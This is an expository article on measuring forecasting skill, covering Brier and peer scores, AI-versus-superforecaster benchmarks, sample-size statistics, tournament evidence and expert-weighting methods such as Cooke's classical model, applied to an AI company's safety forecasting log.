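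### When people answer different questions

Staff will mostly forecast in their own areas, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. If one tester forecasts events that happen half the time and another forecasts events that happen 5% of the time, and both just state the base rate, the first scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.0475.

Averaging scores over mixed questions can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. Someone who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips averages about 0.125. Someone who has no skill on the rare events but lowers their coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, a better score. In a safety log, the rare events may be the ones the company most needs to foresee.

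A fairer method is to compare people only with others who answered the same question. Metaculus does this with its peer score. If two people gave probabilities *x* and *y* to what happened, the first person's score against the second is 100 × ln(*x*/*y*). The peer score averages this over everyone else who answered. On an event that happened, Ana gave 60% and Ben gave 80%, so she loses 29 points against him. On one that didn't, she gave 80% to the actual outcome and he gave 20%, so she gains 139. Over all ten events, the average peer scores are 75 for Ana, −18 for Cleo and −57 for Ben, and they add up to zero.

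The peer score adjusts for hard questions because everyone does badly on them. But it also depends on who else answers, so a tester who forecasts well can still get a negative score if the rest of the team forecasts better. If only one person forecasts a question, they get no peer score, which is likely to happen with unusual warnings.

Difficulty adjustment deals with some of this. ForecastBench estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that from the Brier score, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* If a question comes from a prediction market, its difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For other questions, a statistical model estimates every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together, using people who answered several sets of questions to make the sets comparable. Suppose Omar scores 0.05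 on the questions that Ruth answered and 0.20 on those that Ines answered. The model would treat Ines's questions as about 0.15 harder and subtract that from her score.

The difficulty adjustment works well when many people forecast on both subjects. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) summarizes the institute's simulations, in which difficulty-adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. If Omar is the only person who forecasts on both subjects, though, the adjustment depends on his being equally good at both. The fixed set of questions that a whole panel answers before each release would provide much more overlap.

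Timing can also make scores unfair. Suppose a colleague first enters a forecast on day 13 of the 14-day flattery test, after seeing most of the ratings, and says 10%. If the raters then don't reach the threshold, the colleague scores 0.01 and Ines, who said 45% before the launch, scores 0.20, even though her forecast was harder to make. The company can avoid this by scoring only the forecasts that stood when it made the release decision. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls a score taken at one moment a "spot score". For harms that may appear over months, the company could instead average scores over time, because an updated forecast might still lead it to withdraw the model.

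### An AI forecaster as a common baseline

A company could also have an AI system forecast every question in the log, and calculate each person's edge by subtracting their Brier score from the AI's on the same questions. If an AI had said 30% for each of the ten events, Ana's edge would be 0.13, Cleo's −0.06 and Ben's −0.25. The company could then compare Ana's edge with that of a colleague who answered ten other questions, because both would be measured against the same AI. An AI also doesn't skip awkward questions, and it can provide a second forecast when only one person has forecast a warning.

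The comparison is still rough, because some questions give forecasters more room to beat the baseline. Nobody can gain much on a baseline forecast of 2% that is nearly always right. Dominus found this pattern in 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench, where the average forecaster did best relative to the baseline, the market price, when that price was closest to 50%.

The AI should see the question and the evidence available that day. Like the other forecasters, it should enter its numbers before seeing anyone else's, since it might otherwise copy the staff. The company should not ask a model to forecast the harm from its own release.

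The company also needs to keep the same version running long enough to build up records. When it switches to a better one, everyone's edge will shrink even if their forecasting hasn't changed. It could run the old and new versions side by side for a few months to measure the difference. It should also store the plain difference in Brier scores instead of a rescaled number. Dominus shows that superforecasters (people chosen for top accuracy in past tournaments) lost 4.7 points on ForecastBench's 0-to-100 scale between April and August 2026, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. The scale had moved because the pool of questions got harder.

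### How AI compared with the best human forecasters in 2026

In 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on public questions. ForecastBench and Metaculus both found this, by different methods.

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half come from data series, such as whether an expected inflation rate will rise, and half from prediction sites. In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters' score did not differ significantly from that of the top system, built by Cassi AI (p = 0.41), or from those of entries by xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). Cassi's system was also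 the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction sites.

Metaculus runs a contest between AI forecasting programs (bots) and ten professional forecasters (Pros), whom it selects for their track records on the site. In the spring 2026 contest, both sides answered 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on other questions.

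In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team's head-to-head score was −20, which means the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the score improved to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The Pros' summer lead of 0.26 points corresponds to about 0.3% more probability and is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935).

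The two tests have different leaders. On ForecastBench, an AI system leads on questions from prediction sites. On Metaculus, the Pros remain narrowly ahead as a team, and four of them beat every individual bot in the summer. Metaculus is better designed for this comparison because people and bots answer the same questions in the same week. ForecastBench compares current AI systems with superforecasters' answers from 2024, adjusting for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this method gets less reliable over time, and in July it was planning a new human round for the fall.

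Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' services, adds that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update theirs. The objection is fair, though ForecastBench uses the median of their answers, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. The weakness of the Metaculus contest is its small size. With 99 questions, the spring result was compatible with anything from a Pro lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4.

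Only the best AI systems match the best people. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12 against the Pros. In the spring, the top bot scored −4.5, while teams of two to ten good bots scored around −2. A company that wants an AI baseline should therefore take the median of a few systems with good public records.

### Traps in testing an AI forecaster

An AI can look like a good forecaster by copying market prices. ForecastBench includes a recent market price in its prompts for questions from prediction sites, and Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's answers and those prices. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the price in the prompt. 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. When the institute withheld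 the price from its own basic models, they scored 51.5 on the 0-to-100 scale, where always answering 50% gives 50. With the price, they scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating it.

An AI's forecasts can be tested safely only on questions that nobody can settle yet. Companies will be tempted to use old warnings instead, since the outcomes are already known, but Paleka and colleagues explain why these tests make an AI look better at forecasting than it is. A search engine limited to documents from before a certain date may still return pages that someone edited later. Models sometimes have information about events after their official cutoff date. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a test in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until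 2026. Inside a company, an AI with access to the files could find the post-mortem.

Good results on public questions may not carry over to safety warnings, because most warnings are conditional, for example on the company releasing an update. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in November still thought AI systems were behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

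Alexander also argues that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. If a company's AI baseline has the same bias, any employee who is generally more worried about new models will outscore it, even without knowing which models are dangerous. The company can detect this by scoring calibration and discrimination separately, because general worry can improve calibration but not discrimination.

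## How many forecasts it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose two testers forecast the same events, each with a true 30% chance of happening. Nadia says 30% every time and Tom says 50%. Tom's Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. Nadia scores 0.09 when an event doesn't happen and 0.49 when it does, so she scores better than Tom only if fewer than 40% of the events happen. After ten events, Tom has the better score 15% of the time and ties with her 20% of the time, even though she has the odds exactly right.

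### The size of record needed

How soon Nadia's advantage shows depends on how far apart the two forecasts are. Let *p* be the true chance, which one person states, and *b* the other person's forecast. On a question with outcome *o*, the second person's Brier score exceeds the first person's by

(*b* − *o*)² − (*p* − *o*)² = *b*² − *p*² − 2*o*(*b* − *p*)

Chance affects only *o*, which has a mean of *p* and a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The gap between the scores therefore has

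mean = (*p* − *b*)²
standard deviation = 2|*p* − *b*|√(*p*(1 − *p*))

Averaging over *n* independent questions divides this standard deviation by √*n*, which gives the standard error. Researchers commonly want a gap of at least two standard errors, because luck alone rarely produces one. Setting the mean equal to two standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − *b*)²

For Nadia and Tom, that is 16 × 0.21/0.04 = 84 questions. Smaller differences of opinion take far longer to judge:

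| True chance | Other person's forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 84 |
| 30% | 40% | 336 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,344 |
| 10% | 30% | 36 |
| 10% | 20% | 144 |

For events with a 1% chance, telling a forecast of 1% from one of 2% takes more than 1,500 questions.

With 84 questions, Nadia's expected lead is exactly the required two standard errors, so bad luck will leave her short of that threshold about half the time. The company would need about 170 questions to give her a four-in-five chance of reaching it.

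Few organizations settle that many safety questions. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Only four of its eleven questions asked for a probability, in each case the probability that OpenAI would raise its official rating of a particular danger from its models. OpenAI then dropped one of the four categories, which voided that question. The other three events all happened. The median forecasts for them were 60%, 30% and 65%, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to conclude anything from that score. Open Philanthropy, which forecast regularly, settled 743 predictions in about six years, or roughly 120 a year across its whole staff.

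### Questions that settle together

With eight releases a year, the ten standard questions that a whole panel answers before each release would give each person 80 settled forecasts a year. By the formula, that is nearly enough only if the questions are independent, and ten questions about the same model are not. If the model is much more capable than people expected, that alone may make it do better on the coding test, get around the monitor more often and cause more incidents.

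Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score gaps on any two questions in a group have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Twenty questions about the pace of AI progress, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about two. With a milder correlation of 0.2, the ten questions before each release are worth 3.6, so a year of eight releases yields about 29. Nadia would need three years to reach 84, and by then the company may have changed its models, its tests and half its staff.

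The survey that Epoch AI analyzed shows where such correlations come from. Scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 also tended to forecast faster progress on the benchmarks than everyone else. A single year of fast or slow progress can therefore make most of such a person's forecasts right or wrong together.

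Asking questions on unrelated subjects helps tell skill from luck. The company can also recalculate each person's lead, leaving out one release at a time. If someone's lead disappears without the March release, their record shows little more than that they were right about March.

### The luck of the top scorer

Singling out the best forecaster in a large staff also makes it easier to mistake luck for skill. If 100 employees are equally skilled and their scores differ only by luck, the top scorer will typically finish about 2.5 standard deviations ahead of the average. That lead would be good evidence of skill if the company had picked this person in advance, but it is weak evidence when the company picks whoever scored highest.

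When skill does vary, the top scorer is usually both good and lucky. The skill carries over to the next year and the luck does not, so top scorers tend to fall back toward the average and bottom scorers tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The company can allow for it in advance by shrinking each person's lead over colleagues on the same questions:

estimated lead = observed lead × *n*/(*n* + *c*)

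Here *c* is the number of questions at which skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between people. To estimate it, the company can split everyone's record into odd-numbered and even-numbered questions and correlate people's scores on the two halves. If each half has 20 questions and the correlation is one third, then *c* is 40, because 20/(20 + 40) is one third. A new tester who is 0.05 ahead of colleagues after ten questions then gets an estimated lead of 0.01, while someone with the same lead after 120 questions gets nearly 0.04. For related questions, *n* should be the smaller, corrected number.

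The correction also protects people who start badly. If a tester's first two warnings are both false alarms, their corrected score stays close to the average, and a manager who stops listening at that point is reacting mostly to luck.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It was one of five university-based groups in the tournament from which Karvetski and colleagues took their data, which was sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016), the tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions between 2011 and 2015. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year.

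Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) described the project's first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The project began with 2,246 volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of tests. The second year had 1,648, most of them returning. Over the two years, 199 questions chosen by IARPA closed, after staying open for 102 days on average. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before January 1, 2012. The project paid people for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and posted the best forecasters' scores on leaderboards.

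The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams that discussed the questions online. They also gave some volunteers 45 minutes of training in checking how often similar events had happened, averaging several estimates and watching for overconfidence. After the first year, they put the 60 most accurate people, about 2% of the total, in five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters.

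The table shows each group's average Brier score in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The tournament used a scale from 0 to 2, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are double what they would be on the 0-to-1 scale used so far.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
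| Teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Forty-five minutes of training improved individuals' scores by about 8%, a large gain for such a short course. The true effect may be larger, because some of the "untrained" people had taken a different course the year before. Working in a team helped more, improving untrained people's scores by 17% in the first week and 38% in the last. For a company, discussion improves forecasts but makes it harder to tell who contributed the insight. The log helps with this because it records what each person entered before the discussion.

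Each year the project picked new top performers as superforecasters, and they were far ahead of everyone else. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that for two years in a row, the elite teams did not regress to the mean.

Skill also lasted among forecasters who weren't promoted to the elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 of them through both years. The researchers picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst after the first 25 questions had closed, when forecasters had tried an average of 15 of those questions. The two groups stayed an average of 0.54 standard deviations apart over the remaining questions.

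The figure of 15 questions is much lower than 84 because it comes from averaging over 100 people, which cancels most of the luck. It is far easier to show that a group is better than to show that one of its members is. Part of the lasting gap between the groups must also come from working conditions rather than talent, since people who worked in teams were more accurate and most of them probably stayed in teams.

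Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, avoided that problem by studying 515 of the project's forecasters who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into halves of roughly 20 and found a correlation of 0.74 between the accuracy scores on the two halves. That is high for such short records, probably in part because an open tournament attracts people who range from careless to obsessive. Members of a safety team are probably more alike, so luck would explain more of the differences between their scores.

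Accuracy was less stable over time. Atanasov and Himmelstein estimated the correlation between accuracy in one season and the next at about 0.45. Karvetski and colleagues' figure of 0.70 partly reflected participation. At 0.45, a company can expect someone's lead to shrink by more than half the following year.

### Objections to the tournament evidence

If accuracy normally falls back that much, it is odd that the superforecasters' accuracy did not. Their teams, title and motivated colleagues may have made them look more talented than they were. They did work harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for people in ordinary teams.

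Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, measured the effect of the special treatment by comparing people who had just made the cut for an elite team with people who had just missed it. The two groups had almost the same first-year accuracy, so a sudden difference at the cutoff in the second year must have come from the invitation. The invitation improved accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations, about half the gap between the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters in the earlier study. The treatment therefore contributed substantially to the superforecasters' success. Skill mattered too, since the ordinary forecasters kept much of their advantage without the treatment.

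If a company gives its best forecasters more time, better information and the chance to work together, their forecasts will probably get the same boost, but it will no longer be fair to compare their later scores with everyone else's.

People also chose which questions to answer. The researchers compared each person only with others who had answered the same question, so choosing easy questions gave no advantage. Choosing familiar questions could still help, and the rules encouraged it. Anyone who skipped a question received their group's average score, so people had reason to answer only when they thought they knew more than the others. Such a record may overstate how well someone would do on questions that a manager assigns.

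The questions were also short-term, and none stayed open for more than 418 days. This matters little for a forecast about the two weeks after a launch but a good deal for one about the next decade. There is some evidence that skill carries over from one kind of question to another, though much of it is lost. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which Atanasov and Himmelstein summarize, calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones, and discrimination correlated at 0.44. Calibration inside an expert's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it.

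Success in one tournament doesn't guarantee success in the next either. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes a later tournament, CSET Foretell, in which another team's relative Brier score was four times better than the official "top forecasters" team's.

Skilled forecasters can still score badly on a single question. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters started at roughly 20%, in line with how often such clashes had happened, and went lower as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. On a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31. Anyone who judged the groups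 by this question alone would have picked the weaker forecasters.

### Spotting good forecasters early

Atanasov and Himmelstein advise tournament organizers who can afford it to start with thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions that settle within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. A safety team of 50 that followed this advice would be left with one person. They therefore also looked for signs of skill that appear sooner. For the 515 forecasters who worked alone, they measured how strongly each sign was related to accuracy. Where a sign came from a person's forecasts, they took it from one half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other:

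| Sign of skill | Strength of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the group's consensus | 0.60 |
| Making small changes when updating a forecast | 0.45 |
| Updating forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Scores on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Score on a political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself an expert on the question | 0.00 |

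Past accuracy is the best sign of who will forecast well. Degrees and confidence in one's own expertise, the two signs managers find easiest to use, don't help here. This suggests that a company shouldn't give people's warnings more weight just because they say they know a lot. Expertise may still be useful in AI safety, where outsiders may not understand the question.

A company can give reasoning tests before anyone forecasts, and the free tests worked as well as the commercial ones. But the scores seem to predict accuracy less well as people gain experience. Mellers and colleagues found that the correlation between a pattern-recognition test and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions of the tournament to 0.10 on the last 50.

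In the same study, forecasters' habits predicted accuracy better than their test scores did. Updating often and spending longer on each question together had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy, compared with 0.31 for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness combined. But the updating habit is of little use in a safety log that scores only the forecast standing at the release decision. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the benefit of updating disappeared.

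### Scoring people before anything settles

The second-best sign in the table, closeness to the consensus, can be measured without knowing any outcomes. It is a form of peer prediction, which scores people against one another's forecasts. The simplest version calculates the Brier score with the group's average forecast in place of the outcome. If the group's average is 20%, someone who said 30% scores 0.01 and someone who said 80% scores 0.36. This works because a group's average usually has a smaller error than a typical member's forecast, so people who are often far from the average often have large errors too.

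Such scores are available as soon as several people have answered. Even when Atanasov and Himmelstein used only people's first forecasts, the correlation between the scores and accuracy on other questions was 0.52. In an earlier study they cite, which compared forecasters in pairs, the one with the better peer score after 30 questions was more accurate on new questions about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

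Peer scores can also improve a combined forecast. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested five ways of calculating them on 14 collections of human forecasts. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top tenth of people by peer score, or of the top ten people if that was more. These averages were consistently more accurate than forecasts from four existing methods that also work without track records, and the choice of peer score made no significant difference. The benefit would be small for most safety teams, because keeping ten people from a team of twelve leaves out only two.

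Peer scores have two weaknesses that matter for warnings. People can earn a good score by guessing what their colleagues will say, and the office consensus may be easy to guess even when people can't see the other forecasts in the log. Peer scores also penalize anyone who is right when the group is wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein caution that the scores may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views, and one study they cite found the scores slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones. A company could reasonably use peer scores in the first few months to find people who have misread the questions or are answering carelessly.

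Peer scores should not be used to decide which lone warning to ignore, because they can rank the most accurate forecaster last. Omar, the tester, gave four of the 40 updates a 50% chance of withdrawal and the rest 1%. If all his colleagues had said 5% every time, as Ruth did, their peer scores against a consensus of 5% would be a perfect 0, and his would be 0.022, the worst on the team. But scored against what actually happened, he gets 0.025, which is better than their 0.048.

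## Turning scores into weights

When several employees forecast the same harm, the company has to combine their numbers into one. A performance weight is the share a person's forecast gets in the combined number, based on their track record. Any weighting scheme has to beat the simple average, which gives everyone the same share and needs no records.

### Why the simple average is hard to beat

Averaging estimates improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel. Wang and colleagues cite the classic example, in which the statistician Francis Galton found that the mean of 800 guesses at the weight of a 1,198-pound ox was off by one pound.

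With Brier scores, the benefit follows from a simple identity:

average forecast's score = mean of the members' scores − spread of their forecasts

The spread is the mean squared distance of the members' forecasts from their average. It can't be negative, so the average forecast's score is never worse than the members' mean score. In the earlier example of ten events, Ana, Ben and Cleo had a mean score of 0.27. Their average forecast was 48% for the three events that happened and 35% for the other seven, which scores 0.166. That is better than the scores of Ben, Cleo and the base rate, but not Ana's 0.076.

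Unequal weights can in principle be more accurate than equal ones. Suppose two testers make independent errors, and their forecasts typically miss the true probability by 10 and 15 percentage points. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, which gives the testers 69% and 31%. This lowers the expected squared error by 15% compared with equal weights. But if the company gives the larger weight to the worse tester, the expected squared error is 44% higher than with equal weights. The company has to identify the better tester more than three times in four to reduce the error on average, and it usually has too few settled forecasts to be that sure.

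For decades, researchers have struggled to improve on equal weights. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature in *Aggregating predictions from experts* and found that more advanced methods had brought marginal improvements, with no agreement on which is best. Kahn (2012) reports in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* the prevailing view that simple averages usually beat more complex models, which need more data than human experts typically provide.

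### Cooke's classical model

The best-known performance weights come from the "classical model", which the mathematician Roger Cooke and others developed at Delft University of Technology. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how it works. Experts estimate quantities instead of giving probabilities for events. For each quantity, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For example, a tester might answer 10, 40 and 150 when asked how many of 1,000 attempts to get around a model's safeguards will succeed.

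The analyst starts by asking the experts seed questions, often about ten, from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. A safety team could use results of past tests that its members haven't seen. This would give the company a first track record for each person within days, without waiting for forecasts to resolve.

Next, the analyst calculates each expert's calibration score. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, and a well-calibrated expert's true values should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p*ᵢ, and call the shares that the expert actually gets on *N* seed questions *s*ᵢ. The mismatch is

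2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score falls very quickly as misses pile up. For ten seed questions, with misses split evenly between too high and too low, it works out as follows:

| True values outside the expert's low-to-high range | Calibration score |
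|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

An expert could earn a good calibration score with uselessly wide ranges, so the model also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The information score is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the share of a common background range that interval *i* covers. The background range extends slightly beyond the lowest and highest values anyone gave.

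An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If the three experts in the table have information scores of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, their weights are about 80%, 19% and less than 1%. The third expert gave the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight because the true values fell outside them far too often.

Finally, the analyst gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analyzed, a single expert got all the weight.

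The model averages the experts' whole probability distributions, because averaging only their low and high values can produce a range that no expert believes. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground-beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle values was 533, but the middle value of their averaged distributions was close to 200, even with equal weights.

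Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, put the total labor for an elicitation study at one person-month to one person-year, including a few hours to a week from each expert. A company couldn't repeat that for every release, but it could run the seed questions once or twice a year and use the weights in between.

### Does the classical model beat equal weights?

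Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of the first 45 studies that used it. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison used the same seed questions and scoring formula that had set the weights. A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights. The quantities a study is meant to estimate seldom become known, so researchers set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

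The first such tests had mixed results, which Colson and Cooke summarize. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, and the combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, which raises the combined forecast for heads to 68%. The test then scores that forecast against the missing tail. The argument is sound, but the example also shows how much a single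 question can change the weights.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. The advantage came from narrower ranges, while calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Giving up some calibration for narrower ranges may be a bad choice for a company that worries mostly about surprises.

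The weights were unstable in a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an objection by Bolger and Rowe, who think ten seed questions are too few to judge calibration. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

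Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts are just noise. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the panel's members 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by luck. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, while two or three would be expected by luck alone. They estimate that differences between experts may be pure noise in about a fifth of panels.

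The two sides are partly answering different questions. Most panels contain better and worse judges, and ten questions can expose someone whose ranges are far too narrow. Such narrow ranges are common, since about three-quarters of the 530 experts failed a standard test of calibration. But a company can't tell from ten questions whether a good judge deserves 40% of the weight or 70%. Cooke, who invented the method, co-wrote the tests on the 33 and 49 studies, but Colson and Cooke also describe a test by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, who tried all possible splits of the seed questions in 62 studies and found performance weights significantly ahead.

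### Volcanic risk on Montserrat

Scientists have used Cooke's weights to advise on danger to life on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Aspinall traces the idea to a crisis on Guadeloupe in 1976, when the authorities evacuated a large population for several months because of an eruption that never developed. The scientists argued in public, and volcanology lost credibility. In 1994 Aspinall and a colleague proposed using the classical model in future crises. The following year, the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after lying dormant for 400 years.

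*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes how a panel of scientists regularly assessed the volcano's risk from December 1997, six months after an avalanche of hot gas and ash killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. In later years the panel usually met every six months. Its members typically judged 10 to 30 scenarios for the year ahead, such as a large explosion or the collapse of the lava dome. The panel used the classical model to combine their judgments and fed the results into simulations, which estimated, for example, the chance that the volcano would kill a person living in a particular zone within a year.

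Aspinall and Wadge later scored 110 of the scenario forecasts, 75 of which concerned life-threatening events. The panel's Brier score beat an "uninformed" baseline for 83% of those 75. A simple average of the same scientists' forecasts might also have beaten that baseline, but Aspinall and Wadge don't report that comparison, so the result supports asking experts for probabilities more than it supports weighting them.

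The effect on decisions is also hard to establish. The authorities moved the zone boundaries many times, mostly in line with the panel's estimates, but Aspinall and Wadge could link few if any of these decisions to specific advice. They report that several later flows came closer to populated areas and could easily have killed people if officials had not tightened access in response to the assessments. By 2014 the volcano had caused no deaths since June 1997.

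The panel used the same method to study a single volcano for 17 years, so its members could learn from their mistakes about that volcano. An AI company lacks this advantage because its safety team's experience may be out of date after two model releases.

### Contribution weights

Another approach weights people by how much they improve the group's forecasts. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) scores the group's average forecast on past questions, then scores it again without one member. The difference is that member's contribution. People with negative contributions get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their contributions.

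Contribution weights reward people who are right when most of the group is wrong. This is useful for warnings, because peer scores based on closeness to the consensus penalize those same people. Someone who repeats the consensus can have an excellent individual score but contribute almost nothing.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on a public website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 events in business, politics and other fields. To limit the role of luck, they calculated contributions only for the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. About 220 of these had a positive contribution. The researchers set the weights without the question they were testing. Their 0-to-100 scores convert to these Brier scores:

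| Way of combining the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 0.117 |
| Simple average of positive contributors | 0.135 |
| Simple average of all 420 | 0.163 |
| Weights from past scores, top 220 people | 0.199 |
| Weights from past scores, all 420 | 0.227 |

The contribution-weighted forecast had a 28% lower Brier score than the simple average. More than half of that improvement came from choosing whom to include rather than from giving some people extra weight. The weighted forecast also beat the simple average on 71 of 90 later events. With a log score, the improvement on the original events was only about 7%.

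Weights based on people's own past scores did worse than no weights at all. Budescu and Chen attribute this to highly correlated errors: forecasters tend to do well or badly on the same questions, so individual scores don't separate them well. The volunteers also chose their own questions, so some may have scored well by answering easy ones. A company that weights its staff by raw Brier score could make its forecasts worse.

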